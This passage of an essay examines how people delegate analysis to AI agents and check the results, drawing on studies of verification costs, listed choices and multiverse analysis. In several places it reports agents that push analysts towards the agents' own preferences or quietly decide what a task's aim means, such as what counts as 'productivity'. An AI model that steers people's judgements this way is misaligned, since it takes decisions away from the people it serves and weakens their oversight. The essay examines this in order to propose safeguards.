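Two rounds would cost 80, so the third makes it cheaper to do the work by hand. Of the extra cost, 40 comes from the two additional checks and only 10 from the two additional attempts. But the early drafts mainly show the person what they want, so there is little point in checking them for errors. If a quick look at each of the first two drafts costs 5 instead of 20, the total falls to 75.

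The comparison may also understate the case for using the agent. Someone who doesn't yet know what they want will probably have to redo some of the work even when they do it by hand, so their own cost may be well above 100. On the other hand, the sum leaves out bad results that the checks miss. If handing over the work lets through one extra error in every 20 tasks, and each error costs 1,000, that adds an average of 50 per task.

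### Who gains from checking

The person who decides how carefully to check an agent's work often isn't the one who pays for its mistakes. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses how much of a task to give to AI and how hard to check the result. The worker weighs the chance of success against their own effort. If they catch an error, they redo the task by hand, so the chance of success for delegated work is

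AI's success rate + AI's error rate × share of errors caught × worker's success rate

In the paper's main illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and AI 65%. A success is worth 14 more than a failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer. Delegating without checking therefore lowers the worker's expected benefit by 14 × 0.10, or 1.4, but saves them the effort of doing the task.

Suppose two workers are so bad at checking that they wouldn't bother, and the task takes 1.3 in effort for one and 1.5 for the other. Although they are almost equally efficient, the first does everything by hand and the second delegates everything, so the success rate drops from 75% to 65%. The second worker's employer loses 2.6 from the lower success rate and saves only 0.45, because it bears just 30% of the cost of the worker's effort.

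Behaviour changes abruptly because each delegated case brings the worker the same gain or loss, so a worker who gains from delegating one case gains from delegating them all. Huang and colleagues show that the change becomes smoother if the drawbacks of delegation grow as people do more of it, or if some cases are harder than others. Most jobs mix easy and hard cases, so a manager would probably see a rapid shift rather than a sudden switch.

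Small differences in checking skill can have the same effect. Suppose the task takes 1 unit of effort from each of two workers, and that one could catch at most 41% of the AI's errors and the other 42%. By the paper's formulas, the first does everything by hand. The second delegates everything and checks with about three-quarters of full effort, which catches 35% of the errors. The better checker's work then succeeds 74% of the time, compared with 75% for the other worker. The employer gains only from workers who could catch about 44% or more.

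Better AI can also make results worse. If AI's success rate rises from 65% to 68%, delegating without checking costs the worker only 0.98. A worker who used to do the task by hand, at a cost of 1.3, now delegates it without checking, and the success rate falls from 75% to 68%. Huang and colleagues find that workers who overrate AI over-delegate even more often. In the model, paying people for checking helps if the employer can observe how much they check.

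The paper uses one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases to show how an employer might estimate these quantities. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI, while AI alone matched them in 14. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time and caught an estimated 9% of the AI's errors. The paper's model implies that this clinician should work without AI, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the paper presents the exercise as an illustration, not a test.

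The model covers evaluation better than judgement, because it assumes the worker and the employer already agree on what success is. One extension allows several rounds of checking, but each round is only another chance to catch the same error, and nobody changes what they want after seeing a draft.

### Cheap to produce, expensive to check

Catalini and colleagues compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. They expect automation to keep getting cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. Verification takes human time, and its cost depends on how long it takes for the truth to come out:

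cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience

A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, when the code fails to compile, while a venture capitalist may wait years to find out whether an investment was sound. An expert can often tell from experience how something will turn out, without waiting. But if an expert with four times a junior's experience verifies work in a quarter of the time and earns six times as much, verification costs 50% more with the expert.

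Catalini and colleagues sort work into four kinds by the cost of automating it and the cost of verifying the results. Tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to verify fall in the "safe industrial zone". Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall in the "runaway risk zone". The researchers expect firms to use agents there anyway, because each firm keeps the gains while other people bear much of the risk. Work that is hard to automate stays with people, whether its results are verifiable (the "human artisan zone") or not (the "pure tacit zone").

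They offer this as theory and do not measure either cost in real firms. Slow feedback is also a problem when people do the work. An investment takes just as long to succeed or fail whether a partner in the firm or an automated agent chose it, so the delay alone is no reason to prefer the partner. The firm might still prefer the partner because the partner has a long record of past investments, or because investors can hold a person liable.

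Catalini and colleagues recommend a "sandwich", in which people set the intent, machines execute, and people verify the results and take responsibility for them. They warn against having AI do the verifying, since it may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work. But this arrangement leaves nobody in charge of the choices that come up during execution. The farming cooperative's board, for example, could have had every calculation verified without learning that an agent had effectively chosen what productivity meant.

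### Four kinds of task

As agents get better at execution, it becomes more useful to ask whether anyone can say in advance what they want from a task than whether a machine can do it. Combining that question with how much effort it takes to check the result gives another four cases.

| | Result is cheap to check | Result is expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim can be stated in advance** | Matching a company's ledger to its bank statements | Finding every email about a known product fault among 50,000 |
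| **Aim becomes clear during the work** | Choosing the main chart for a board presentation | Drawing up a hospital's ten-year building plan |

The ledger is the easiest to hand over, because the accountant knows what a match is and can quickly see whether the totals agree. Nesta gives agents similar work, such as joining messy data or carrying out an existing analysis plan. Its staff handle questions that need judgement, subject knowledge or expertise in methods.

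A lawyer can easily check the emails the agent found, but would have to read all the others to be sure it missed none. One compromise is to read a random sample of the others. Suppose the agent rejects 49,000 emails, and the lawyer reads 300 of those at random and finds nothing relevant. The lawyer can then be about 95% confident that the agent wrongly rejected no more than 1% of them. That could still mean up to about 490 missed emails, which may be acceptable in an internal review but not in a lawsuit.

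A manager may not know which chart illustrates the point until they see several, but looking at a chart takes seconds, so they can review several rounds quickly. The agent can also produce far more versions than a colleague would have the patience to make.

The hospital plan is the hardest to hand over because doctors and local residents may need months to respond to each draft, and some consequences will appear only after the building opens. The planners can still give an agent well-defined tasks, such as estimating the cost of a new ward or forecasting patient numbers, while they decide what the hospital is for.

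People can easily misjudge whether a task is ready to hand to an automated system. Counting customers can seem as clearly defined as keeping a ledger, until somebody has to decide whether to include paused accounts. A manager could check by asking two colleagues to write down, separately, exactly what they would count. If their answers differ, the aim isn't yet clear enough to hand the task over.

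Even a clear aim may not fully control what an agent does. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed the same evidence differently depending on how a medical question was framed. Telling one model exactly which effect to estimate reduced this influence but didn't eliminate it.

### Asking first and arguing both sides

The researchers who found that the cooperative's analysts mostly adopted their agents' preferences proposed two remedies, according to IT之家. The agent could ask for the person's view before giving its own, or it could present the best case for each side, but the researchers' trial did not test either remedy.

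Its results give some reason to doubt that asking analysts for their view first would be enough, since analysts who had already taken a side often switched when the agent disagreed. But they hadn't necessarily written down their reasons, and a written answer would at least let the analyst or a reviewer see later what had changed. Researchers could test the idea by randomly assigning some analysts to record a view on each choice before the agent comments.

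Arguing both sides should stop an agent from pushing everyone towards its own favourite, but the agent would still decide which choices to argue about and which two sides to present. If it presented only two options, counting just cancellations or counting all pauses, the directors might never think of counting only pauses longer than 30 days.

### Listing the choices and showing the alternatives

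An agent could instead finish the job and then list the choices it made. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent finds a real price that fits the request, but assumes that all the children live in the state. The teacher checks the price against the website and learns of the non-resident surcharge only on arrival. A list that included "assumed state residents" might have prevented this, if the teacher had noticed that item and realised that it affected the price.

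Their experiment suggests that a list of analysis choices is weak protection on its own. The 48 participants, who knew some statistics but were not experts, considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether larger groups of capuchin monkeys win more fights. For one question, they saw a single analysis with a list of the choices behind it and a reason for each. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses side by side, with the choices that led to each result. They stated their beliefs before and after seeing the analyses.

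Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured how far people moved towards an extreme result:

weight = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

Showing people the alternatives reduced the weight they gave the result by about 0.28, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). They also spent about 138 seconds longer on the analyses and found the task more demanding. Nine analyses had little clear advantage over three, so a small selection may be enough.

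The people who saw a single analysis had the list of choices but rarely suggested specific alternatives when asked what they would try next. The experiment had no group without a list, so it can't show whether the list helped. It also probably exaggerates the benefit of alternatives, because the single analysis always had an extreme result, which would mislead people more than an ordinary one.

A list of choices can also leave out the one that matters. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 items from AI agents' analyses didn't fit a fixed set of categories, and that in one example a choice outside the categories changed the conclusion.

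### Working in short rounds

Stopping an agent early lets a person correct it before it has built much on a wrong assumption. The experiments described earlier, on agents that ask questions or offer options, tested parts of this approach. But they measured task completion or user satisfaction, not whether the person's priorities determined the result.

Short rounds suit the chart better than the hospital plan, because the person has to look at something in each round. Short rounds may also give the agent more chances to influence what the person wants. A manager who wants to avoid this influence could ask for several different drafts in the first round instead of one draft with a recommendation.

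### Running every defensible version

When an analysis takes little effort to run, researchers can see how much each choice matters before settling on one version. In a multiverse analysis, they list the defensible options for each choice, run every combination and see how often the conclusion changes. The cooperative's four choices, with two options each, would require 16 analyses (2⁴).

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents the same stock-market data and the same six questions. The agents disagreed widely, mostly because they made different defensible choices. Whether they measured trading volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation in their estimates of how it had changed. Criticism from AI reviewers barely reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it a great deal, but largely because the agents copied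 those reports.

Gao and Xiao then divided the work differently, among four agents. One listed the choices in a published study, another threw out invalid options before anyone had seen the results, a third ran the remaining combinations and a fourth reviewed the work. Assessing ten studies took hours and cost tens of dollars per study. People still set the scope and decided what it meant if a conclusion depended on a particular choice.

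*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applied a similar method to 324 finance papers. When a paper's main claim was that an effect ran in a particular direction, only 25% of the defensible versions of the analysis supported it, on average. The AI agents may be part of the reason for the low figure, because they reproduced only 42% of the original estimates and often had to rebuild the data. Among the claims they did reproduce, an average of 41% of the versions supported the claim.

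A single choice decided the result for 16% of these claims. In papers where any choice made a difference, the one with the largest effect was most often how to define the outcome, the same kind of choice as deciding what counts as a customer leaving.

Running every combination of choices quickly becomes infeasible. The median finance paper involved 26 choices, which would make about 67 million combinations even with two options each. The agents therefore varied only the four to eight choices they selected as most important. Deciding which choices to vary and which options are defensible takes judgement, and it is harder outside statistics. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) extends the approach to open-ended questions, where it is much less clear which decisions an agent should vary.

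When the method works, it shows which choices need a person's attention. The two customer counts, 4% and 7%, fall on either side of the board's 5% threshold, so the directors have to decide what counts as leaving. If the threshold were 3%, the campaign would go ahead under either definition, and the directors could let the agent choose one.

But a manager who wants the campaign can also run both versions and show the board only the 7%. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) warns that AI makes such selective reporting easier and harder to detect. Registering a plan in advance guards against it, but that is difficult for people who need to see something before they know what they want. The subscription company could show its directors a few dozen real paused accounts and have them agree on a definition before anyone tells them the totals. The directors would then see enough to decide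 what counts as leaving without knowing which definition would justify the campaign.
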